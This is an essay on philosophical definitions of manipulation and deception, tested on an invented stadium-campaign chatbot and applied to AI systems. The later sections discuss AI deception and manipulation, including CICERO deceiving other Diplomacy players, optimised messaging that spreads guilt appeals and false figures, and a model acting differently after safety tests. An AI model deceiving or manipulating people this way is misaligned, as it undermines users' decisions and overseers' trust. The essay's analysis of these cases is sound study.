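Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", whereas coercion interferes with their options. On one interpretation, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would do this if such messages worked as people imagine, which they probably don't, but hardly any everyday tactic does. All four of the chatbot's messages get Elena to think about the vote, so none of them is manipulation if this interpretation is taken literally.

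A looser reading counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which is too broad. It would include Adam's story, graphic films about texting at the wheel, and a parent asking a child to imagine being on the receiving end. It would even include dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what a candidate is usually like. Defenders can widen "reason" to include emotion, but then they have to say which emotional appeals are legitimate, which is what the test was supposed to settle.

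More recent accounts focus on whether the influence makes someone's reasoning worse. Jason Hanna describes at least some types of manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Moti Gorin, also quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen even when the target reasons well. Roughly, the manipulator chooses what to say because it works, whether or not it points to a good reason.

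Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, adds that manipulators need their targets to keep thinking. Getting someone drunk or hitting them on the head also stops them from acting on their reasons, but nobody would call that manipulation. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting Aunt Polly's fence, because Tom has pretended to enjoy it.

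According to Renzo, a manipulator may lead people to fail to do what they have reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. For instance, you would be doing the second if you got a colleague to support a policy against discrimination purely by suggesting that the boss will be impressed. So even if the stadium is a good idea and Elena ought to vote for it, the company could still manipulate her into doing so.

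Elena can say how a message felt to her, but not whether the sender was manipulating her or was sincerely mistaken. Another of Renzo's examples shows why. Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence for a false claim, that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In one version Al dislikes Clint and knows the claim is false, and in another he honestly believes it. Bianca's experience is the same in both, so she can't tell from it whether Al is manipulating her.

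These accounts deal better with emotion. If Elena cares about bored teenagers and the new hall will hold hundreds of them, Adam's story helps her see a reason she really has, as McKenna's factory-farming video can for its viewers. If the hall will hold only twenty children, the same story makes her reasoning worse.

It is still unclear which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons and moral from prudential ones, and that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders choose among them. The choice affects how we judge the tailored message, because the prospect of making friends on match days is a good reason concerning Elena's own life but a weak one concerning how a whole town should use its land. Gorin's wording makes the message look worse, because the software was searching for whatever would move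 her and would have flattered her instead if it had inferred that she was vain.

### Trickery

Many accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trick that leaves people with a faulty mental state, often a false belief. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) extends this beyond beliefs. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's "psychological levers", each of which has an ideal setting. Acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

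| What the manipulator adjusts | Its ideal | One of Noggle's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | It is true | A swindler poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her savings |
| Attention | It goes to what is true and relevant | Iago plants suspicions, so that Othello takes a misplaced handkerchief as proof of infidelity |
| Desire | It matches what the person thinks there is most reason to do | B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway |
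| Emotion | It fits the situation and gives each fact its due weight | Hansel sulks about dinner, though it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant |

Claudia Mills had defined manipulation in a similar way, as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. But not every manipulator offers reasons. Barnhill mentions people who bake cookies before showing buyers round their house, because the smell makes an offer more likely. A bakery that leaves its cookies by an open window is not manipulating anyone, since a delicious smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

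The main strength of this account is that it sorts emotional appeals by whether the emotion fits the situation. Noggle holds that you don't manipulate someone by vividly describing starving children in Rwanda if you want him to give their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Barnhill makes the same point about guilt with a second case about Janice and her father. Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and over a weekend her father repeatedly tells her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and returns it. He is as persistent as he was about Brazil, but this time he thinks her guilt is appropriate.

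The chatbot's guilt appeal is like the weekend about Brazil. People can vote against a stadium for decent reasons, and the campaign manager presumably knows this, so the manager is trying to make Elena feel guiltier than she should. Telling Adam's story is persuasion if the manager thinks his case is typical and deserves the attention, and manipulation if the manager knows it isn't typical.

These verdicts all depend on what the manager believes, because Noggle defines the ideals by the influencer's own beliefs. He gives two reasons. First, lying works the same way, since you lie if you assert what you think is false, even if it turns out to be true. Second, he thinks a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and they can be sure only of their own view of what is true and fitting. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*,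 considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

The drawback is that sincere people can't be manipulators, however bad their views. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, and neither does an advertiser who believes the advertisement. Noggle accepts both results, adding that the sincere racist may be doing something worse than manipulation. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the fear is faulty whatever the speaker thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

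Noggle's standard is also hard for an outsider to apply. To decide whether Smith has manipulated Jones into a rage, he says, you need to know how much anger Smith thinks is reasonable, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. He concludes that it is better to teach people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame. He was thinking of friends, lovers and strangers, though, and an organised campaign may leave better evidence of intent because somebody has to write the instructions.

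Barnhill accepts most of this account but thinks it too broad. In one of her invented cases, Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions which look tough will get him re-elected. If Bush then invades a country to win an election, he falls far short of any ideal, but Rove has only given him information and advice. In another, Dick Cheney flatters Bush as the kind of man who makes tough decisions, knowing that Bush is insecure and needs to see himself that way. Barnhill calls only the second case manipulation. Her amended definition requires that the person fall short in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. In her simpler version, manipulators make people succumb to a weakness, or create one and exploit it.

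This version fits the tailored message well, because the software searched for a weakness and found Elena's loneliness. It still leaves open whether she succumbs to that loneliness. She may simply learn of a useful way to meet people, or her loneliness may lead her to vote for a stadium that she thinks the town will regret.

Trickery accounts have more trouble with tactics that involve no trick. Suppose a man tells his wife that he will be unpleasant all week if she visits her sister, and he means it. She believes him and stays at home. Most people would say that he manipulated her, even though she has no false belief and her annoyance is appropriate.

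### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this kind of case in a 1986 book about informed consent. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but possible. They use "manipulation" for influence that, like the doctor's, neither convinces someone nor leaves them without a choice.

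This is a natural account of nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. It also covers the guilt appeal, provided that refusing would be unpleasant for Elena, even if it only meant an uncomfortable evening. Refusing a company's information service would probably be only slightly unpleasant, but refusing a companion chatbot she had talked to every night for months would be harder. A chatbot can also keep nagging without getting tired.

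Pressure is too narrow to be a complete definition of manipulation. Iago puts hardly any pressure on Othello, and Elena loses nothing by ignoring the tailored message. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and say only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. The middle of the scale is also too broad because, as Klenk points out, it includes the well-dressed job candidate.

### Attempts to unite or replace the tests

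If some manipulators trick people and others pressure them, the simplest definition of manipulation covers either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow took this approach in 1978, first defining manipulation as influence through deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when someone aims it at a weakness that will make the target give in, so he dropped pressure as a separate item.

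Barnhill retells his best-known example. A man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him into staying home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she cheerfully admits it. She hides nothing and deceives nobody, but she is counting on a desire she expects he won't be able to resist.

The tailored message is manipulation by Rudinow's definition, because the manager regards Elena's loneliness as a weakness. The guilt appeal probably is too. But "weakness" can be read broadly. Barnhill includes tender-heartedness among the traits that guilt trips exploit, and if tender-heartedness is a weakness, then Adam's story exploits it as well. The definition also doesn't explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses should count as the same thing.

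Noggle's later book, *Manipulation* (2025), offers the explanation that all manipulation induces a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgement. If Elena still thinks the stadium is a bad idea but votes for it to relieve a nagging sense of guilt, she has made the second kind of mistake.

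People who give in to pressure may not always act against their better judgement, as Shlomo Cohen has argued. The patient with the demanding doctor may calmly decide that a good relationship is worth a course of tablets. A defender of the pressure account could answer that this patient has accepted a trade-off and hasn't been manipulated. That answer is consistent, but the defender then loses one of the examples that made the account attractive.

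Cohen, in a book that also appeared in 2025, denies that any definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree and that there is no sharp boundary. What they share is a metaphor, in which one person operates another like a mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, the features that make the metaphor apt include:

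- an intention to influence the person in this mechanical way
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the person doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

The tailored message has most of these features. The guilt appeal exploits a vulnerability and produces an unwanted feeling, but it is transparent. The story has perhaps one or two, and the argument has almost none. An assessor can therefore report how manipulative each influence is, which seems to fit the cases better than a yes or no. But two assessors can agree about every feature and still disagree about whether the whole amounts to manipulation. Cohen also applies the word to harmless things, such as putting a shy guest at ease by non-rational means, and he doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad. Calling an influence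 manipulative is therefore a much milder criticism under his account.

Barnhill finds an earlier version of this idea, by Felicia Ackerman, tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when readers produce seventeen counterexamples to her own definition. The debate continues in an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, which De Marco and Davies introduce in *Manipulation*, an editorial for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Comments from four more philosophers are due in March 2027.

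Some writers think that ethical judgments needn't wait for a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill argued in 2022 that for many practical purposes it is enough to find the feature that provokes the charge of manipulation and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable. Sophie Gibert holds that people can answer the important moral questions without defining the word, because she thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. An assessor who followed this advice would ask whether a company may use a resident's loneliness to choose what to tell her before a vote, instead of asking whether the tailored message is manipulation. This is a better question in many ways, but people who write rules still need to say what the rules cover. Sunstein argues that a rough definition will do, as long as it picks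 out the practices that regulators ought to stop.

### The four messages compared

| Test for manipulation | Argument | Story | Guilt appeal | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bypasses reasoning entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Makes reasoning worse | No | Only if Adam's case is unusual | Yes, if her guilt is excessive | Depends which reasons count |
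| Trickery, by the influencer's own standard | No | Only if the manager thinks it misleads | Yes, unless the manager believes it | Depends how much the manager thinks loneliness should matter |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes, if refusing is uncomfortable | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | Only if sympathy is a weakness | Probably | Yes |
| Induces a mistake | No | Only if she gives it too much weight | Yes, if her guilt is excessive or she votes against her own judgement | Only if loneliness distorts her choice |
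| Cluster of features | Hardly at all | Slightly | To a fair degree | Strongly |

The argument passes every test partly because the example assumes it is complete. If the manager knowingly left out the twenty-minute queues, the rest of the message would still be accurate, but it would be a trick by Noggle's standard and would make Elena's reasoning worse. The manager would be like McKenna's historian, who writes soberly but picks only the convenient facts.

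Only the crudest test gives an outright "yes" for the story. Under the other tests, the answer depends on facts about the hall or on what the manager believes, so an assessor would learn little from counting emotional passages. The useful facts are how many children the hall would serve and whether Adam's experience is typical of theirs.

### Disagreements that change the assessment

Whether manipulation must be hidden affects what a company has to fix. Klenk says that definitions "function like searchlights", revealing some problems and obscuring others, and that designers who start from different definitions will probably build different systems. A team that equated manipulation with hidden influence could deal with the tailored message by adding the line "We are showing you this because you seem lonely." Elena might be horrified, but the influence would no longer be hidden. The same team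 would send the guilt appeal unchanged. A team that worried only about pressure would delete the guilt appeal but keep the secret profile.

It is sensible to use at least one test for concealment and one for open pressure, as some messages need both. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The shaming is open, but the user may not know where the assistant got its information. Klenk favours a different criterion, on which manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the target.

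The other dispute with large practical consequences is whether to judge the guilt by the manager's standard or by an objective one, because this determines what evidence an assessor needs. To apply an objective standard, the assessor needs the message and the facts about the stadium. Noggle's standard also requires the campaign's instructions or an honest account from the manager. The two standards lead to different verdicts when the sponsor is a true believer. A manager who sincerely thinks every no-voter betrays the town's children is not manipulating Elena by Noggle's standard, though her guilt is just as excessive.

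An assessor can record the two findings separately. The guilt is out of proportion, which is a good reason to ask the company to change the message, whatever anyone believed. Accusing somebody of setting out to manipulate her also requires evidence about the manager.

Other disagreements about the definition matter less. Noggle classes lying as manipulation and Barnhill excludes it, but a lie is objectionable either way. An assessor can also object to both tricks and pressure without knowing whether they share a single essence. It does matter whether "manipulation" implies success. Barnhill holds that you have manipulated someone only if the influence worked, while Noggle defines the attempt. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's draft messages before its release can find only attempts, because the chatbot hasn't influenced anyone yet, and should call them attempts at manipulation.

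## Applying the tests to machines whose intentions are unclear

Most tests for manipulation describe something a person does on purpose. Noggle's, for instance, depends on how guilty the manipulator thinks Elena ought to feel. While a campaign manager approved each of the stadium chatbot's messages, an assessor could at least look into the manager's intentions. If the agency now lets the software run by itself, the assessor can no longer judge each message that way.

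Each evening the chatbot sends residents a mixture of a hundred short messages that a language model has written. The software counts how many recipients then say they will vote yes, and the next evening it sends the successful messages more often. One of the hundred is the guilt appeal about letting down the town's children. Suppose it wins over 6 percent of the people who receive it, while each of the others wins over 4 percent. If $p_k$ is the guilt appeal's share of all messages on evening $k$, and the software adjusts each message's share in proportion to its success rate, then

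$$p_{k+1} = \frac{0.06\,p_k}{0.06\,p_k + 0.04\,(1-p_k)}.$$

The guilt appeal starts as 1 percent of the messages and grows to 57 percent after twelve evenings and 97 percent after twenty. Nobody at the agency wrote it, read it or decided to make people feel guilty. The formula would have increased an honest argument's share just as quickly if it had won over 6 percent.

Systems like this already exist. Klenk mentions website tools that test several designs on visitors and automatically install the one that performs best, which may be one that tricks visitors or wears them down. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that clicks, users' mood and their agreement in conversation could serve as easily collected feedback for training a persuasive model. The model might learn tactics that its operators don't understand.

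### Whether the system manipulates anyone

The guilt appeal would be manipulation on several tests if the manager had typed it, and Elena feels the same guilt either way. The simplest answer is that software can't manipulate her, because it has no intentions. Language Log's *AI deception?* objects to reports that models lie "on purpose", because those reports credit chatbots with communicative intentions without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. If software has no intentions, the guilt appeal is an unintended hazard, and nobody can blame the software for it. But this answer would also let the agency avoid the charge of manipulation simply by not reading the messages it sends.

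Others allow that the system manipulates Elena in a looser sense. Klenk cites Nyholm for the idea that we might speak as if generative AI manipulates, and Pepp and colleagues for a discussion of defining manipulation without intention. The looser sense fits the stadium software quite well. The guilt appeal spread because it worked and would have dwindled if residents had ignored it, much as a human manipulator drops a tactic that fails. Describing the system this way is convenient, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, just as people can say a vending machine cheated them without holding it responsible.

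A third possibility is that the wrong lies in the designer's lack of care. Marcia Baron holds that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That describes the agency, which wanted yes votes and left the software to find ways to get them. Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may not be enough to identify manipulation, because someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked them to stop also goes too far. Careful designers pose another difficulty. If the agency had screened out every guilt appeal it could think of and the software had found a new kind, nobody would have been reckless, but residents would be under the same pressure.

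On Klenk's own view, an influence is manipulative if it is aimed at some goal and the means weren't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target, so recklessness isn't required. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress, for example, uses whatever will get the parent's money and doesn't care whether the message gives the parent a good reason to pay. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without concern for whether it is true. With software, an assessor can look at functions instead of aims. If a video site's "watch next" button is there to keep people watching and not to show them reasons to watch, it is manipulative whether or not anyone intended that.

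By this standard the guilt appeal is manipulative, since the software kept it only because it got residents to say yes. Klenk suggests checking this by working out which message the system would have chosen if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing the two. The agency could rerun the same hundred messages and score them by how many residents can afterwards give the correct rent and the likely length of the queues. If the software no longer selects the guilt appeal, the appeal's earlier success had little to do with informing residents.

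If the accurate argument about rent and queues had won instead, the software would have kept it for the same reason, so Klenk's view seems to imply that this argument would be manipulative too. He acknowledges the risk that generative AI is necessarily manipulative, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. The view is therefore best used to criticise how a system selects its messages, and an assessor who also has to judge the messages themselves needs another test.

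### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines manipulation that designers didn't intend. It discusses four things that a definition of manipulation might include, but doesn't settle on one definition.

The first is an *incentive*, which exists if a behaviour increases the system's reward during training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to the quantity the system maximises. In the stadium campaign, one path runs from the message to Elena's guilt, from her guilt to her stated vote, and from her vote to the count of yeses. Because the path passes through her guilt, the system has an incentive to change how guilty she feels. It may never act on this incentive, for instance if it has too little data to learn that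 guilt leads to more yeses.

Here, a system *intends* a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Without this condition, a system that tried things at random and happened to send one covert, harmful message would count as a manipulator. One proposed check is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. The stadium software would pass, since its formula cuts the share of any message that stops working, but multiplying shares by success rates is hardly planning. Carroll and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their scheme to European law, uses intent mainly to separate systematic manipulation from the incidental kind, and on that reading the software probably has intent.

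*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Like the hidden-influence test, this requirement wrongly excludes the guilt appeal, since Elena can see what it is doing and can still close the chat. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. Some researchers still build it into the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which would also exclude the guilt appeal.

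To establish *harm*, an assessor has to compare what happened to people with what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult because people's opinions change anyway, and because calling a political change harmful is itself a political judgement. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. This definition also covers a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn faster, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

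### Systematic false beliefs

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) have an easier task in *AI Deception* because they define only deception. By their definition, an AI system deceives people if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and it needn't literally have beliefs or goals to do so.

Park and colleagues' best-known example is CICERO, which Meta developed to play the board game Diplomacy and trained to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this is deception on almost any theory of what goes on inside the model. Even someone who thinks that language models only play roles can ask whether those roles are deceptive.

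The definition is also useful for falsehoods that nobody planned. Suppose the language model mistakenly gives the stadium's rent as €4 million a year instead of €400,000 in one of the hundred messages. That is an accident, but if the software then sends the false figure to half the town because the error wins votes, the residents' false belief is part of a pattern that serves another end, and the system is deceiving them.

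Park and colleagues also count models as deceptive when their training, which rewarded imitation rather than truth, leads them to repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. That seems too broad, because nearly any error a language model learned from its training text would then be deception, and the term would no longer distinguish a system that bluffs to win from one that learned from bad sources. The requirement that deception be systematic also excludes a single well-placed lie. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, adds that the false belief must produce an outcome that benefits the system. This condition adds little if a benefit is just a higher score, and any stronger reading requires an account of what is good for software.

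Jones and Bergen distinguish a model that bluffs from one that was badly taught. They call deception *strategic* when it depends on rewards or instructions, so that the system would give true answers if those were rewarded more. The false rent figure is strategic in this sense, because the software would drop the figure if using it lost votes.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, requires more for strategic deception. The system must have internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false, a desire for the target to accept it, and a belief that the system's behaviour will bring this about. These states must also produce the behaviour. By Berger's standard, a system needs very little to have such states, and even a thermostat has simple ones. But the stadium software keeps only a table of messages and success rates,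 with no information about the actual rent, so it doesn't strategically deceive anyone in Berger's sense.

Berger thinks that purely behavioural definitions group simple cases with more dangerous ones. This matters for a model that might behave well during a safety test and differently afterwards. For the stadium campaign, Jones and Bergen's definition is more practical, because residents are equally misinformed either way and the agency can show an assessor what the software rewarded.

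### Likely effects and the features behind them

An assessor who has only the messages can use the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, which replaces intention with likelihood. AI outputs are manipulative if they meet three conditions:

1. The system produces and communicates them in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. They do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
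3. They do it in ways likely to undermine people's cognitive autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

The guilt appeal is manipulative if it is likely to lead residents to make worse decisions, whether a manager or a formula picked it.

El-Sayed and colleagues also map the psychological mechanisms by which a model persuades people and the model features that contribute to each. The examples in the last column apply their map to the stadium.

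| Mechanism | Some contributing features | In the stadium chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | "You clearly love this town as much as I do" |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", a human name, simulated feelings | It goes by Sofia and says that the old pitch makes it sad |
| Personalisation | Remembering past chats, adapting to views or personality | The match-day message for lonely newcomers |
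| Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise | "As a traffic engineer, I've checked the figures" |
| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform, stirring up negative emotions, threats | The guilt appeal |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring, cherry-picking | It gives the rent at once but mentions queues only if someone asks |

They regard some of these mechanisms as more harmful than others. Personalisation does little harm by itself and can be part of a good argument, as when someone with a history of burnout is given reasons to take a break that fit their situation. But it can make other tactics more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at anxious people. Rapport is riskier, because a chatbot that professes friendship suggests feelings it doesn't have. Developers can use the map to decide whether to switch off a chatbot's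 memory or stop it from saying that it is sad, without first settling what the chatbot intends.

The definition works less well when the harm depends on context. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair conversation. The match-day message is a more serious problem. Someone who read only the text would see a true, friendly remark and would probably let it through, because the text doesn't show that the software sent it to Elena after inferring that she is lonely.

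### What people would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses a case much like the stadium case, in which a political campaign has a model write and send individual text messages. Some of the messages mislead voters, although nobody on the campaign staff knew or intended this. He therefore ignores the sender's state of mind and judges a message by its effect on the recipient.

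A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

For a yes-or-no question, a message is deceptive under this test if it moves someone's probability further from the one she would reach after careful study. Suppose Elena puts the probability that the stadium will make money for the town at 0.3, and would settle on 0.5 after a weekend with all the documents. A message that moves her to 0.6 isn't deceptive, because it reduces her distance from 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.1. A message that moves her to 0.8 is deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right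 direction, because it leaves her 0.3 away.

Tarsney chose this standard over a simple test of truth because he doesn't want AI systems to mislead people for their own good. A system meant to produce justified beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people would justifiably conclude that vaccines are generally safe. His standard also covers true statements that mislead by omission.

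Tarsney's test has two awkward results. First, if Elena would vote yes after reading everything, then a guilt appeal that gets her to vote yes isn't manipulative, however bullying it was. Tarsney means to judge outcomes, not processes, but Renzo would say Elena did the right thing for the wrong reason. Second, semi-ideal conditions don't require people to think well. Suppose a resident is convinced that the council has forged its accounts, and would remain convinced after any amount of reading. If the chatbot shakes his conviction by giving him the accurate rent figure, it moves him away from what he would endorse, so the test counts the accurate figure as deceptive.

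Tarsney also estimates that applying the test properly to a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. He proposes AI systems that check other systems' statements and add missing context, along with rules requiring AI-generated content to carry the name of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. In the stadium campaign, the prompt might just be "Write a hundred short messages about the stadium", which looks innocent, so an assessor would also need the record of what the software counted as success.

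### Who answers for the result

When people use a model as a tool for an obvious wrong, responsibility is easy to assign. Tarsney notes that scammers who have a model write their phishing emails can be prosecuted as if they had written the emails themselves. Responsibility for the stadium campaign is harder to assign because each organisation did something fairly ordinary. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap", in which the usual ways of holding people liable do not cover the behaviour of a learning machine.

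Unclear machine intent leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than it seems to. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety even when it acts unpredictably. As with invented facts, the agency only had to foresee that a search for whatever wins votes might find something unfair, and it could have had someone read the most successful messages before they went out. It also chose the score that guided the search. Since the agency had the most control, it should bear most of the responsibility for the result.

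The property company is responsible for what it paid the agency to do. If the contract rewards the agency for every yes and includes no terms about methods, the company is encouraging the same indifference that Klenk criticises. The developer of the language model is less directly involved, because it probably knew nothing about the stadium. It is still responsible for how readily the model writes guilt appeals or invents figures, and for telling customers about these tendencies. Tarsney suggests that a model's creators might be legally responsible when it slanders someone, though a sufficiently prominent disclaimer might protect them.

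Whether the user shares responsibility is more controversial. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that a model's training and the user's projections together produce some deceptions, as when people respond to a friendly chatbot as though it were a friend. The paper discusses *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide contend that ChatGPT became his main companion and reinforced his dependence on it. Narwane and colleagues call for models of "distributed responsibility", but acknowledge that calling users complicit may seem harsh and that children are less able to resist.

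Knowing how users contribute shows where a warning or an interruption might help, but it is a poor reason to shift blame onto them. If a company designs a chatbot to feel like a friend, it can hardly excuse itself by pointing out that users treated the chatbot as one. Elena couldn't see the other ninety-nine messages or the count of yeses, so she couldn't know why the guilt appeal kept arriving. But a user who asks a model to write a guilt trip for someone else chooses the tactic and the target, and is responsible for the message much as if they had written it.

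Responsibility can also change while a campaign is running. Suppose Elena complains in the second week, and the manager finally reads the guilt appeal, sees that most of the chatbot's messages now use it, and leaves the software on. From then on, the assessor no longer has to ask what a machine intends, because a person has chosen to keep sending the message.

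## Judging false and misleading content generated by models

The guilt appeal about letting down the town's children contains no factual claim to check. Other messages make factual claims, which can mislead Elena in quite different ways.

- The ordered falsehood: the property company's own forecast is that the stadium will create 90 permanent jobs. It tells the agency to have the chatbot say 900.
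- The invented falsehood: the agency tells a language model only to win as many votes as it can. The model writes that a stadium in a Danish town cut youth crime by a third. There is no such stadium.
- The plain error: Elena asks a general-purpose chatbot, which has nothing to do with the campaign, when the polling station closes. It answers ten o'clock, but the station closes at eight.
- The misleading truth: the stadium chatbot accurately describes six studies that favour stadiums and leaves out four that don't. Meanwhile an account called Tom from Mill Lane posts accurate remarks about the plans, although Tom doesn't exist.

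The wording of a false claim seldom shows how it came about. An assessor needs to see the model's instructions to find out whether someone ordered the claim. To tell whether the model invented the claim to persuade or simply made an error, the assessor can use Jones and Bergen's idea of strategic deception, change the instructions and run the model again. If the claim about the Danish stadium disappears when the instructions are to inform residents rather than persuade them, the persuasive aim probably produced it.

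Models will make some errors whatever their instructions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue for answers to reasoning questions. It made false statements in 96 percent of conversations when it had to defend a wrong answer, and in 4.8 percent when it defended a right one. Nearly half of that 4.8 percent concerned a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave a height for the shrunken Mount Everest that was several times too large.

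### What the frameworks conclude

Jones and Bergen cite a widely accepted definition on which you lie if you state something you don't believe so that someone else will believe it. By this definition, the company lies about the jobs, just as it would if it dictated the figure to a secretary. The agency doesn't lie about the Danish stadium, because nobody there had heard of it and so couldn't have disbelieved the claim, but it does break its duty to check what it tells people. The duty against lying also doesn't cover the six studies, and many people who would never lie feel free to choose which facts they present.

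Jones and Bergen follow Susser and colleagues in treating deception as manipulation that works by giving people false beliefs. This definition covers the jobs, the Danish stadium, the six studies and Tom. Jones and Bergen also use "deception" loosely enough to include the wrong closing time, but concede that "incidental falsehoods" may be a better name for such errors. The narrower usage seems preferable here because it distinguishes mistakes from lies, which Park and colleagues' broad definition did not.

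Harm-based views rank the cases differently. The claim about the closing time could be the most harmful if Elena arrives at nine and can't vote, while the claim about 900 jobs does little damage if nobody believes it. Ranking by harm is a sensible way to decide which falsehood to correct first, but a poor way to judge whether the company behaved acceptably, since the company would have done nothing wrong whenever its lies caused no harm.

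| Case | Duty against lying | Deception as manipulation | Harm-based view | Indifference to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered: 900 jobs | The company lies | Yes | Depends on who believes it | No, the company knows the figure and hides it |
| Invented: the Danish stadium | No lie, but careless | Yes, if the persuasive aim produced it | Depends on who believes it | The clearest case |
| Error: the closing time | No lie | No, on the narrower usage | Possibly the worst | Depends how the developer trained and tested the model |
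| Misleading truth: six studies, Tom | No lie | Yes | Depends what people do as a result | Disputed |

### Indifference to truth

The last column comes from Frankfurt's account of bullshit, to which Klenk compares manipulation. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter misleads us about "his enterprise", because he seems to be telling us how things are when he is doing something else.

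This fits the Danish stadium case well. If the model had happened to name a real town where crime fell, the agency would have been just as careless, because nothing in its process would have stopped a false claim. An assessor who finds a sample of messages accurate should therefore also find out why.

It is less clear that a machine can be indifferent in Frankfurt's sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, works the way he described, and calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that applying his term to chatbots misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology. The objection is a good reason not to apply the word to everything a language model writes, because it would then cover a correct closing time as well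 as a wrong one. The objection does little to defend the agency, which consists of people who chose to reward only votes.

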